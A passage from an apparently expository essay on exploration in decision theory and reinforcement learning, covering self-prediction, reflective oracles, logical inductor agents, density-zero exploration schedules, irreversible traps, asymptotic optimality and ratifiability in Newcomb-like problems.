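She argues against the idea, inherited from Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints. She doesn't name Levi or Spohn, but her examples count against the first step of Levi's argument, that certainty makes an option unavailable. Levi can still define "available" so that this step is true. But then it is less clear why an agent should mind that only the best option is available, since working out which option is best may take a lot of thought.

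### What the denial would mean for an exploring agent

Levi's denial applies to options that an agent controls, and he assumes that the agent will carry out whichever option it chooses. An epsilon-greedy agent doesn't have this kind of control over its actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it goes left with probability 0.95 if it intends to go left and 0.05 if it intends to go right. Its options in Levi's sense are its intentions, so he could accept both conditional probabilities while denying that the agent has a probability for either intention. Given these conditional probabilities, any overall probability the agent has for going left must be between 0.05 and 0.95.

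Even if an agent can't assign probabilities to its own choices, a rule that sets each action's probability to at least ε can still work, provided that a random number generator enforces it, because the rule doesn't have to depend on the agent's predictions of what it will do. The agent couldn't use the ratio formula for conditional expected utility, because that formula divides by the action's overall probability. Levi prefers theories that take the probability of each consequence given each action as basic. These theories avoid division by zero, but a learner still needs a way to obtain those conditional probabilities.

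The denial is a greater problem for a rule that forces an action when the agent's own probability for it is too low, because the rule cannot be applied if the agent has no such probability. But a designer can write a program in which one part computes a number for each action and another part reads it. A market price for "the agent goes left" is such a number. Philosophers may disagree about whether to call it a belief, and Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* traces some of the apparent disputes in this debate to terminology. Whatever the number is called, once the program reads it before acting, the number is no longer useless to the decision in the way Spohn describes.

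Rabinowicz describes a milder form of the denial, in which one module of the mind predicts and another chooses without seeing the prediction. This resembles a program of this kind. Hiding the prediction would also keep the agent from reacting to it. An exploration rule that reads the agent's self-model makes the agent react to its prediction, which can leave it with no correct prediction to make.

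### An agent that defies its own prediction

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and p is the probability it gives to going left. It goes left if p is below one half, and right otherwise. As before, F(p) is the probability that the agent then goes left, so F(p) is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise. No value of p equals F(p), because the agent always goes the opposite way from the one it predicts. For example, if it gives left a probability of 0.3, it is certain to go left.

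*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the possibility that no one can always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't randomise. The contrary agent shows one way this could happen. An outsider who keeps the forecast secret can work out what the agent will do, but this becomes difficult when the forecast is one of the agent's inputs.

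An agent can behave like this without being perverse. Rabinowicz mentions Death in Damascus, in which a man believes that Death is waiting in whichever of two cities he will choose. As he becomes more confident that he will go to one, the other looks safer. Let p be his probability that he will go to the first city. If staying alive is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, going to the first city is worth 1−p and going to the second is worth p.

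These two values change smoothly with p, but the best choice changes abruptly. At p = 0.499 the first city is slightly better, so he goes there with probability 1, and at p = 0.501 he goes there with probability 0. If F were continuous, a consistent prediction would have to exist, because F(p) can't be below p at p = 0 or above p at p = 1, so the two would have to be equal somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1. But choosing the best action makes F jump past the point where it would have equalled p.

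At p = 0.5 the cities are equally good, so a man who wants the best choice may take either, or pick at random with any probability. If he picks the first with probability 0.5, his prediction is correct and he has no better choice. In effect, F(0.5) can now be any number from 0 to 1, which fills the gap in the graph. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers cases like this, in which a rule permits a range of responses at some points.

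Forced exploration only makes the jump smaller, so the same remedy works. If the agent tosses a fair coin on its non-exploring steps, p is still 0.5. If the switch came at p = 0.97, an agent without exploration would have to go left with probability 0.97. An agent that explores with ε = 0.1 can go left with probability at most 0.95, so it intends to go left every time and correctly gives left a probability of 0.95.

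### Reflective oracles

Randomising when two actions are equally good solves the problem for one small agent. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) extends the idea to all programs that make queries about one another. It starts with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help in general, because a program that uses one can't predict other programs that also use one.

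Their solution is an oracle O that answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with a probability greater than p?" M may toss coins with any rational bias and may itself consult O. It must stop with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such M and every rational p between 0 and 1,

- if P(M outputs 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1;
- if P(M outputs 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

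If the two probabilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability. Its answers to separate queries are independent, even when a program repeats a query.

The contrary agent is now the program M = 1 − O(M, 0.5). It queries O on whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer.

| If M outputs 1 with probability | the oracle answers | so M outputs 1 with probability |
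|---|---|---|
| more than 0.5 | 1 every time | 0 |
| less than 0.5 | 0 every time | 1 |
| exactly 0.5 | 1 half the time | 0.5 |

Only the last row is consistent. M contains no coin toss, so all of its randomness comes from the oracle. If M's query used 0.8 instead, M would have to output 1 with probability 0.8, so the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.2.

To show that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a complete table of guesses. It lists the probability that each program outputs 1 and the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question. They then define which revisions of a table are allowed:

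1. If a program's output probability is above the p in a question about it, the revised probability of answering 1 is 1. If it is below, the revised probability is 0. If they are equal, any value is allowed.
2. If a program's first step is an ordinary calculation, its revised output probability is that of the program that remains after the step.
3. If the first step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, the revised probability is the average over the programs that might remain, weighted by how likely each is.

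A general version of Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some table is an allowed revision of itself. That table describes a reflective oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues don't discuss exploration, but their proof already covers it. An agent that takes every action with probability at least ε is a program that tosses a coin, explores on one result, and consults the oracle on the other. The proof permits these coin tosses as long as ε is a rational number, so it needs no change. For example, suppose the contrary agent explores with probability 0.1, and picks its output with a fair coin when it does. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the agent outputs 1 with probability 0.05 + 0.9(1−q). This is 0.5 when q is 0.5, as before.

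The paper also shows how an agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, numbered 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be their utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a coin that lands heads with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

does so more than half the time, and takes action 1 if the answer is 1. In the five-and-ten problem, with the ten as action 1, the probability is (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the agent takes the ten. If the utilities are uncertain, the program samples them from a model of the world, and that model may contain other agents that use the same oracle.

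This agent doesn't need to try the ten, because its designer has supplied a model of what each action would cause. The oracle makes predictions about agents consistent, but it doesn't reveal what an untried action does. It is also idealised. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find suitable answers to some finite sets of questions by solving an ordinary game, but they don't offer a practical algorithm for the general case. Their agents handle more than two actions by comparing them in pairs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs, as part of work on universal agents.

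### More than one prediction can be consistent

Consistency does not always determine what an agent does. For example, let M = O(M, 0.5), so that M does whatever the oracle predicts it is likely to do. The oracle's answers are consistent whether M always outputs 1, always outputs 0, or outputs each half the time, and the definition does not favour any of these cases.

The same can happen when an agent is trying to do well. Suppose two copies of an agent have arranged to meet but can't communicate. Each gets 1 if both go to the café, 3 if both go to the park, and nothing if they go to different places. Each copy uses its own probability p of going to the café as the probability that the other will go there. It treats the other's choice as fixed, so its expected payoff is p for the café and 3(1−p) for the park.

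| Probability of the café | Value of the café | Value of the park | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three predictions are consistent. The agent may therefore predict itself perfectly, choose the best action given its prediction, and still get a third or a quarter of what it could have had. The two certain choices are also ratifiable, which means each still looks best once the agent is confident of making it.

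Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for their oracles in general. Agents that choose as the paper describes always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of the game results from some reflective oracle. Empty threats and mutual waiting, which game theorists have tried to exclude, are therefore possible.

Forced exploration doesn't reliably exclude them either. If both copies explore with ε = 0.1, an agent that intends to go to the café expects to find the other there with probability 0.95. The café is then worth 0.95 to it and the park only 0.15, so it keeps its intention. The bad choice stops being consistent only if the exploration rate exceeds one half.

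### Exploration triggered by self-prediction

Garrabrant's revised market agent explores by taking action a if its self-model predicts a with probability below ε. The chicken rule would force a only if the agent proved that it wouldn't take a.

Suppose the agent always estimates that avoiding a is better, so it takes a only when this rule forces it to, and let ε be 0.01. If it predicts that it will take a with probability 0.005, it takes a with probability 1, and if it predicts 0.02, it takes a with probability 0. The only prediction that can be correct is 0.01, which requires the agent to take a 1 per cent of the time. An agent that followed the rule literally would never take a when its prediction was exactly 0.01, so it would have no consistent prediction. With a reflective oracle, the rule becomes M = 1 − O(M, 0.01), where an output of 1 means taking a. The oracle returns 1 with probability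 0.99, so the agent takes a with probability 0.01.

The resulting probabilities differ slightly from those of the epsilon-greedy rule, which shares ε among all the actions. Here each action the agent would otherwise avoid has probability ε. With k actions, ε can't be more than 1/k, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

A logical inductor can produce nearly the same behaviour without an oracle or a coin. Garrabrant has described several algorithms in which an agent consults an inductor's prices for statements about its own output. In the simplest, the agent goes left in round n if the price of "the agent goes left in round n" is below 0.5, and goes right otherwise. In a biased version, the designer replaces 0.5 with any other probability, such as ε.

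Suppose ε is 0.01 and the price is above 2 cents in infinitely many rounds. The agent doesn't go left in any of these rounds, so a trader could sell a share each time and never pay out. If the price were instead below half a cent in infinitely many rounds, the agent would go left each time, and a trader could buy a share for less than half a cent and collect $1. A logical inductor doesn't allow unlimited profits of this kind, and the same argument applies to any other fixed distance from 1 cent. The price therefore converges to 1 cent.

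In any one round, the price is a definite number that determines the agent's action. The traders' orders have to change continuously with the prices, so no trader can switch from buying to selling at a single point. Without this restriction, a trader could profit by buying whenever the price was slightly below 1 cent and selling whenever it was slightly above. The restriction serves the same purpose as the oracle's random answers. It also ensures that the inductor can find a suitable price in each round, even though the agent's behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold.

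The agent's actions then look random to the traders, but they aren't independent coin tosses. Garrabrant notes that in the one-half version the proportion of left turns must keep returning arbitrarily close to one half, but doesn't have to converge to it. The same is true within any set of rounds that is easy to compute. The agent may go left many times in a row, so a designer who needs exploration spread evenly over time can't rely on this rule.

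Garrabrant applies the rule to a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. An agent that picks the action with the better predicted chance of winning may go right forever, for the same reason that the market agent kept taking the five. If the agent has an exploration clause for each action, as in the five-and-ten problem, its probability of going left converges to 1−ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent then wins 99.5 per cent of the time. A questioner called it awful that accurate beliefs require such an addition. Garrabrant agreed, but thought it was the best remedy available.

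In his last variant, the agent keeps the exploration clauses but no longer compares its chances of winning. It asks what it probably did, given that it won, and copies that distribution. If it goes left with probability p, it wins with probability p + (1−p)/2, so the probability that it went left, given a win, is

2p / (1 + p).

If we start from p = 0.5 and repeat this calculation, we get 0.67, 0.8, 0.89, and so on towards 1. With the exploration clauses, the only consistent value is again 1−ε. Without them, p = 0 would also be consistent, because an agent that always goes right will find that it went right every time it won. In this game, unlike the one with the café and the park, exploration removes the bad prediction, because any small chance of going left grows when the agent copies its winning choices.

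## How rarely can an agent explore and still learn?

Garrabrant's market agent learns to take the ten, but because its exploration rate never falls, it keeps taking the five in a fixed share of rounds. He later proposed a way to let the rate fall to zero without restoring the rich trader's protection.

### Enough exploration at a fading cost

Let ε_n be the probability that the agent explores at step n. The rich trader loses its bets against a good action only when the agent takes that action, so the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … must be infinite to guarantee that the trader goes bankrupt, however much money it has. ε_n must also approach zero for the loss from exploring to fade.

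The table compares three schedules, counting from step 2.

| ε_n | Average number of explorations in the first million steps | Over all steps | Over all powers of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 1/2ⁿ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1/n | 13.4 | unlimited | 1 |

Exploring at a constant rate bankrupts the trader, but the agent's loss from exploring never shrinks. At a rate of 1/2ⁿ, the loss shrinks, but exploration becomes rare so quickly that, if the draws are independent, the agent has a 58 per cent chance of never exploring. A trader with moderate wealth can survive this rate.

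The rate 1/n seems to meet both requirements, though slowly. If the trader sells one share per round and loses 99 cents whenever the agent explores, $10 would last it about 37,000 rounds on average, and $1,000 would last more than 10⁴³⁸ rounds.

The last column shows a worse problem. If the trader bets against the good action only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it will face only one exploration on average over all time. It can afford that loss, so the agent may get all of these steps wrong. This would hardly matter if all steps counted equally, because powers of two become very rare. But suppose step n is worth up to $n when n is a power of two, and every other step is worth up to $1. From step 2 to step 1,024, the ten powers of two are then worth up to $2,046 in total, and the other steps only $1,013.

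In the market agent, a trader can prevent the exploration by buying enough shares in "the agent takes this action" to hold their price slightly above the threshold ε_n. At successive powers of two, a share costs about 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, so buying one share each time costs about $1 in total. If holding the price takes 1,000 shares each time, the trader can prevent exploration at these steps forever for about $1,000.

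A slower decline doesn't help. If ε_n is 1/log₂ n, the trader can choose steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the probabilities are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Garrabrant pointed out that any quickly computable rate that falls to zero fails in this way, because a trader can find steps that are sparse enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes the same weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning. An epsilon-greedy agent with a rate of 1/t may never learn about something visible only once every 2ᵗ steps, and with a slower decline it may still miss rarer events.

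### Density-zero exploration

Garrabrant's solution is to spread exploration over every set of steps that a trader could pick out. It is known as density-zero exploration, because the proportion of steps on which the agent explores falls to zero. It uses three definitions:

- A set X of steps is efficiently computable if some program can decide whether step n belongs to it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
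- p(X) is the weight of the set X. Every efficiently computable set has a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. A designer can obtain them by assigning probabilities to the programs that provably run in polynomial time.
- X_n is 1/k if step n is the kth member of X, and 0 if step n is not in X.

The probability of exploring at step n is then

ε_n = Σ_X p(X) · X_n.

Suppose the set of all steps has weight 0.5, and the set of powers of two, starting from 2, has weight 0.25. Step 1,024 is the tenth power of two, so these two sets contribute 0.5/1,024 + 0.25/10, or about 0.025. At step 1,025 they contribute only about 0.0005. The agent therefore explores much more at powers of two than it would at a rate of 1/n, and hardly at all at most other steps.

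The total is large enough because, at the kth member of any set X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. If X is infinite, these probabilities add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite if the weight p(X) is positive. A trader that bets against a good action on every step in X therefore runs out of money. It can't avoid this by choosing a set that is harder to compute, because traders also have to run in polynomial time.

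The rate also falls to zero. For example, it eventually stays below 2 per cent. Some finite collection of sets carries at least 99 per cent of the weight. After some step, X_n is below 0.01 for each of these sets, so together they add less than 0.01 to ε_n. The remaining sets can add at most their total weight, which is no more than 0.01.

This is consistent with Garrabrant's point about quickly computable rates, because no polynomial-time program can compute ε_n. If one could, a trader could use it to list steps at which the rate was below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. That list would be an efficiently computable set on which the probabilities had a finite sum, which the construction rules out. The agent therefore needs more computing time for its schedule than any trader may use for its bets.

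The guarantee also takes effect extremely slowly. Suppose the rich trader bets only at the powers of two, whose weight is 0.25, and other sets don't interfere. Its $10 will then last for about 2 × 10¹⁷ powers of two. Most sets have far smaller weights.

### Slow feedback

The market agent's exploration depends on prices, so we must prove that the agent explores infinitely often on each set. The natural argument is by contradiction, as it was for a fixed threshold. If the price of "the agent explores" was about 1/k at the kth member of some set, but the agent explored only finitely often on that set, a trader could sell one share at each member. The sales would bring in about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and the trader would pay out on only finitely many shares. No logical inductor allows a trader to make such an unlimited profit.

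The argument can fail if the trader has to wait a long time to learn whether the agent explored. Each sale could still cost the trader $1 until the result arrives, and its total risk is limited, so it can't have too many sales open at once. Suppose the result for the kth member arrives only at member number 2ᵏ, and the trader keeps one sale open at a time. It can sell at members 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, for 50 cents, 25 cents, 6.25 cents and then almost nothing. It earns about 81 cents in all, so there is no contradiction. This wouldn't happen with a constant exploration rate, because each sale would bring in the same amount however long the trader waited for the next.

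The researcher who raised this difficulty still strongly expected the agent to explore infinitely often, and later added a note that a mild assumption is enough to prove it. The assumption is that the set contains an efficiently computable sequence of steps on which each result arrives before the next step in the sequence. Members 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 are the start of such a sequence. Density-zero exploration gives this sequence its own weight w, so the agent explores on the sequence's jth member with probability at least w/j. A trader who sells only on these steps can therefore collect w, w/2, w/3 and so on, which again adds up to an unlimited amount. The assumption fails only if the delays grow too fast for any efficient program to keep up.

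### Actions that can't be undone

Density-zero exploration keeps its cost low only if each action has short-term effects. Suppose one of the actions is a button that destroys the agent. If the agent presses it with probability 1/n at each step from step 2, its chance of surviving to the end of step 1,000 is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1,000 = 1/1,000.

At a constant exploration rate of 0.01, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000. If the rate is 1/2ⁿ, starting at n = 2, the agent has a 58 per cent chance of never exploring and so surviving forever. When the draws are independent and none of them is certain, the agent can survive forever only if the exploration probabilities have a finite sum. But bankrupting every trader requires an infinite sum, so no schedule allows both.

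*Musings on Exploration* gives three examples of actions an agent should not explore: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. The post adds that the usual setting for logical inductor agents hides the problem. Each round has a separate utility, so the setting cannot represent an action that ruins all later rounds.

A commenter on the post suggested that an agent could learn mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate. Only a few agents would then be harmed. The post's author replied that the standard rule still makes each agent explore infinitely often, however much it has learned from the others.

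### Learning to act optimally in every world

Researchers in reinforcement learning reached the conflict from another direction. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether one agent could eventually act optimally in every deterministic world that a computer program can simulate. They scale values to lie between 0 and 1, and call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world,

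V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0.

The history h is everything that has happened so far, V*(h) is the best value still achievable after h, and V^π(h) is the value of what the agent will do. For an agent to be weakly asymptotically optimal, only the average of V*(h) − V^π(h) over time has to approach zero.

No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if a program can compute how the agent discounts future rewards. A simple version of the proof uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a world where going up always earns 0.5 and going down earns nothing. Each time the agent goes down, its value is at most 0.45 instead of 0.5, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop going down. A second world is identical up to that point, but afterwards the next move down earns nothing and every later one earns 1. The agent sees the same things as in the first world, so it keeps going up and gets a value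 of 0.5 when it could have had 0.9.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that the proof depends on the agent being deterministic. An agent that randomises can explore less and less often without ever stopping, for example at a rate of 1/t. They describe one that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, including random ones, provided it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and its exploration rate tends to zero because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn.

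Weak optimality is easier to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of possible worlds and usually acts as if the first one that fits its experience is real. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. The bursts have to get longer over time because some discoveries take several unusual actions in a row. A rate of 1/n failed at the powers of two, but it is enough here because weak optimality allows mistakes on a set of steps whose share of the total approaches zero.

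This agent is not computable, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable deterministic agent can do as well. For any such agent, one can write an environment that runs a copy of it, gives a reward of 0 for the action it is about to take, and gives 1 for any other. Their result for the bursting agent also assumes a constant discount factor. Even weak optimality can be impossible if the agent's foresight grows in proportion to its age, so that at step 1,000 it gives as much total weight to rewards after step 2,000 as to those before. Testing whether a long detour leads to more reward would then take up too large a share of its life.

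Both definitions compare the agent with the best it can still do from where it is. An agent that has entered an inescapable hell therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable for learning in worlds where mistakes can be irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem that shows why. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside help, the agent can't know which is which before choosing, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result.

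### Agents that try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a lenient standard, but it still requires enough exploration to be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event is accessible if a recognisable type of situation recurs infinitely often, and there is a computable plan of fixed length that causes the event with at least some fixed probability above zero whenever the agent starts it in that situation.

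The theorem assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. An agent already getting the maximum would have no reason to look for anything better. For the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, the conclusion holds even without this assumption.

Suppose a robot works near a cliff, and each walk to the edge has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a fall. The proof runs as follows:

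1. Suppose the robot walks to the edge only a finite number of times, say seven.
2. Some computable world matches everything it has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever after an eighth walk.
3. The robot has to become optimal in that world too. As long as it never takes the eighth walk, it can't tell the two worlds apart, and in the second one it stays well below the maximum it could have. So it must take the eighth walk.
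4. The same argument applies after any number of walks, so the robot walks to the edge infinitely often.
5. Its chance of not having fallen is 0.99 after one walk, below 1 per cent after 500, and goes to zero.

A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents, except that the dangerous opportunity has to recur on a positive fraction of all steps.

The robot can avoid the fall only if it loses the opportunity to fall, for example because its legs stop working. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, and argue that for an advanced agent in the real world this would be a huge loss of ability. That seems too strong. If someone builds a wall along the cliff that the robot can't climb, the robot can't fall either, but it may have lost very little ability.

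More importantly, the theorem applies only to agents that must do well in every computable world, including one where the eighth walk leads to paradise. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he had to accept that he might be missing something wonderful.

They also give an example of a Bayesian agent that makes the same choice. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to this change never happening. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, which is better than the safe 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the reward will never change rises to 102/103. Another try then has an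 expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. The agent is not asymptotically optimal, since the uncertain action might start giving 1 at step 101, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable, which is hard to dispute if the alternative is certain destruction.

Exploring forever is safe in a world that allows recovery. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call a world recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite series of mistakes. To guarantee that an agent can learn to earn this average, they also require recovery to be quick enough that the loss from k mistakes grows more slowly than k. For example, a million mistakes might reduce total reward by only a thousand units. If the possible worlds can be listed and all meet this condition, a single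 policy earns the best average in every one. Leike proves a related result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a possible world at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. In recoverable worlds, the agent's average shortfall per step compared with the best policy goes to zero.

### Does a trap depend on how one describes it?

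A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argues that whether a world contains a trap depends on how we divide up our uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.5, and both otherwise lead to hell. If we treat this as a single world whose outcomes are random, A is the best action, and an agent that takes it and ends up in hell has made no mistake.

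One can also describe the same situation as four deterministic worlds, with the agent unsure which is real. If the two actions' results are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both actions lead to heaven | 0.35 |
| Only A leads to heaven | 0.35 |
| Only B leads to heaven | 0.15 |
| Both lead to hell | 0.15 |

In the third world, A is a trap because it permanently denies the agent a heaven it could have had. Taking A carries a 15 per cent risk of this, and no policy does well in both the second and the third world. But the agent's experience and expected value are the same under either description. The commenter similarly argues that a strategy that is optimal if quantum events are truly random might look suicidal to someone who knew a deeper theory that predicted them.

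The commenter concludes that nobody can realistically design an agent that almost certainly escapes every trap, but that designers can aim for one that acts optimally given their own beliefs. This is a good reason not to demand success in every possible world, but it doesn't support forced exploration, because A has the higher expected value under both descriptions. With ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent takes B in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers its chance of heaven from 0.7 to 0.69. It makes this choice only once, so it can't use anything it learns.

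## What does a random action teach an agent whose choices are predicted?

Even where exploration is cheap and no mistake is permanent, its results can mislead an agent if someone predicts what the agent will do.

### Explored and chosen actions

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats the difference between explored and deliberately chosen actions as a larger problem than the danger of bad actions. Someone who knows how the agent thinks can predict its deliberate choices but not a private random draw.

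Garrabrant's example adds a bonus to the five-and-ten problem. The agent takes 5 or 10, and also gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the 5. Let the bonus be 100 times the predicted probability that the agent takes the 5. The predictor knows which action the agent prefers and that the exploration rate ε is 0.1, but it can't tell when the agent will explore.

| Agent's usual choice | Bonus | Total if it takes 5 | Total if it takes 10 | Average |
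|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 14.75 |
| 5 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 100.25 |

The agent would do far better by usually taking the 5. But in either row, taking the 10 at random brings 5 more than taking the 5 at random, because the random draw doesn't change the prediction. In Garrabrant's version, the prediction is the market's price for "the agent takes the 5", which the agent can read before it acts. The traders therefore treat the bonus as a known constant and learn that the 10 is worth 5 more at any price. The agent learns to take the 10 and averages 14.75. Its estimates are correct, but it can't learn from any single exploratory action what would happen to the bonus if its policy changed.

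If the predictor could also foresee the random draws, the agent would learn to take the 5 instead, because taking the 5 during exploration would earn it 105, while taking the 10 would earn it only 10.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability who tries to imitate the agent. Suppose the imitator cooperates with the same probability as the agent, and the payoffs are those used earlier (2 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, 3 and 0 if only one defects). If the agent usually cooperates, that probability is 0.95, so cooperating earns 1.9 and defecting during exploration earns 2.9. The agent learns to defect, the imitator gradually follows, and the agent's average falls from 1.95 to 1.05. Spohn's cooperative equilibrium needed the two players' rare defections to be correlated, and independent exploration removes that correlation.

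### Ratifiable choices

Philosophers had already described the kind of choice on which such an agent settles. In the early 1980s Richard Jeffrey proposed a maxim of ratifiability, which, as Rabinowicz (2012), in *Ratifiability and stability*, puts it, tells an agent to make decisions that he can ratify once he has made them. The maxim relies on a gap between choosing an act and performing it. An agent who has chosen A can still ask how well he would do if he performed B instead. His choice of A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

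E(U | choose A, perform A) ≥ E(U | choose A, perform B).

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the agent's choice, rather than to the act that follows, and is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent who has chosen one box expects $990,000 from taking one and $991,000 from taking both, so the choice is not ratifiable. An agent who has chosen both boxes expects $11,000 from taking both and $10,000 from taking one, so that choice is ratifiable.

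Most people rarely choose one thing and do another, so the right-hand side of the formula, the value of performing B when the agent has chosen A, is usually hypothetical. An exploring agent regularly chooses one action and performs another. If its random draws are independent of the prediction, the average result when exploration makes it perform B estimates this value, not what the agent would get if it chose B.

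Jeffrey's theory was evidential, but in the early 1980s ratifiability became a popular addition to causal decision theory, as a response to apparent counterexamples. *Back to ratificationism?* gives an example in which a white box contains $1 if a predictor expected the agent to open it, and otherwise $1 million. An agent who thinks these amounts equally likely expects $500,000.50 from the white box, far more than the black box could contain. But once he has chosen the white box, he should conclude that it almost certainly contains $1 and that the black one contains $1,000. So the white box is not ratifiable. The black one isn't either, because choosing it suggests that the million is in the white box.

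One response to such cases is to let the agent stay undecided, in a state where neither option looks better than indecision. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz points out that some problems have neither a ratifiable act nor a stable state of indecision, and says he isn't sure what to recommend there.

### Newcomb-like decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) connected ratifiability to ordinary learning agents. Its motivating example is a self-driving car that randomly picks a careful or an aggressive style each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving might perform better in the experiment. If a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut them off, and trips become slower and less safe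 than they were on the experiment's careful days.

A Newcomb-like decision process has a finite set of situations S, a finite set of actions A, a discount factor γ, and two random functions:

- T(s, a, π) gives the next situation.
- R(s, a, s′, π) gives the reward, which is bounded.

The transition function T and the reward function R may both depend on the policy π, which they would not in a standard problem. They have values even for actions that π never takes. The process is continuous if a small change in the policy's probabilities makes only a small change in T and R. Bell and colleagues think many real cases are continuous, because an observer who estimates a policy by sampling its actions will respond gradually to changes in it.

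This version of Newcomb's problem has one situation. The policy takes one box with probability p. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and taking both always pays 5 more. The average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10. For any fixed p, though, taking both boxes is better.

The agents they study estimate a value for each action in each situation and then choose mostly by those values. The estimates can come from Q-learning, Sarsa or Expected Sarsa. To choose actions, the agent uses either the epsilon-greedy rule with a fading ε or a softmax rule, which gives action a the probability

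π(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/β).

β is the temperature. If one of two actions has an estimate 1 higher than the other's, it is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. In most of their results, β falls towards zero.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest true value, given that the agent follows that policy. Their main theorem assumes that the agent becomes greedy in the limit and that its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges. Under these assumptions, any policy the agent converges to must be strongly ratifiable in every situation the agent visits infinitely often. If some other action were better under that policy, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this, and the agent would move away from the policy.

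In continuous processes, all three learning rules meet the accuracy condition if the agent explores forever and uses suitable step sizes. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so such an agent can't converge to the policy that earns 10.

If the agent doesn't explore enough to learn the value of every action, a weaker result applies. The actions it keeps taking must be equally good, but an action it has dropped may be better. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box. An agent that stopped exploring early could settle on one box and earn 10 because it never found out that taking both gives 5 more. Forced exploration corrects the agent's belief about taking both boxes, and this rules out the best policy, which is to always take one.

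Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy. In some problems, a ratifiable policy is also the best policy. For example, in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and responds optimally, a policy can be ratifiable only if it guarantees the agent as much as any policy could.

### Agents that never settle

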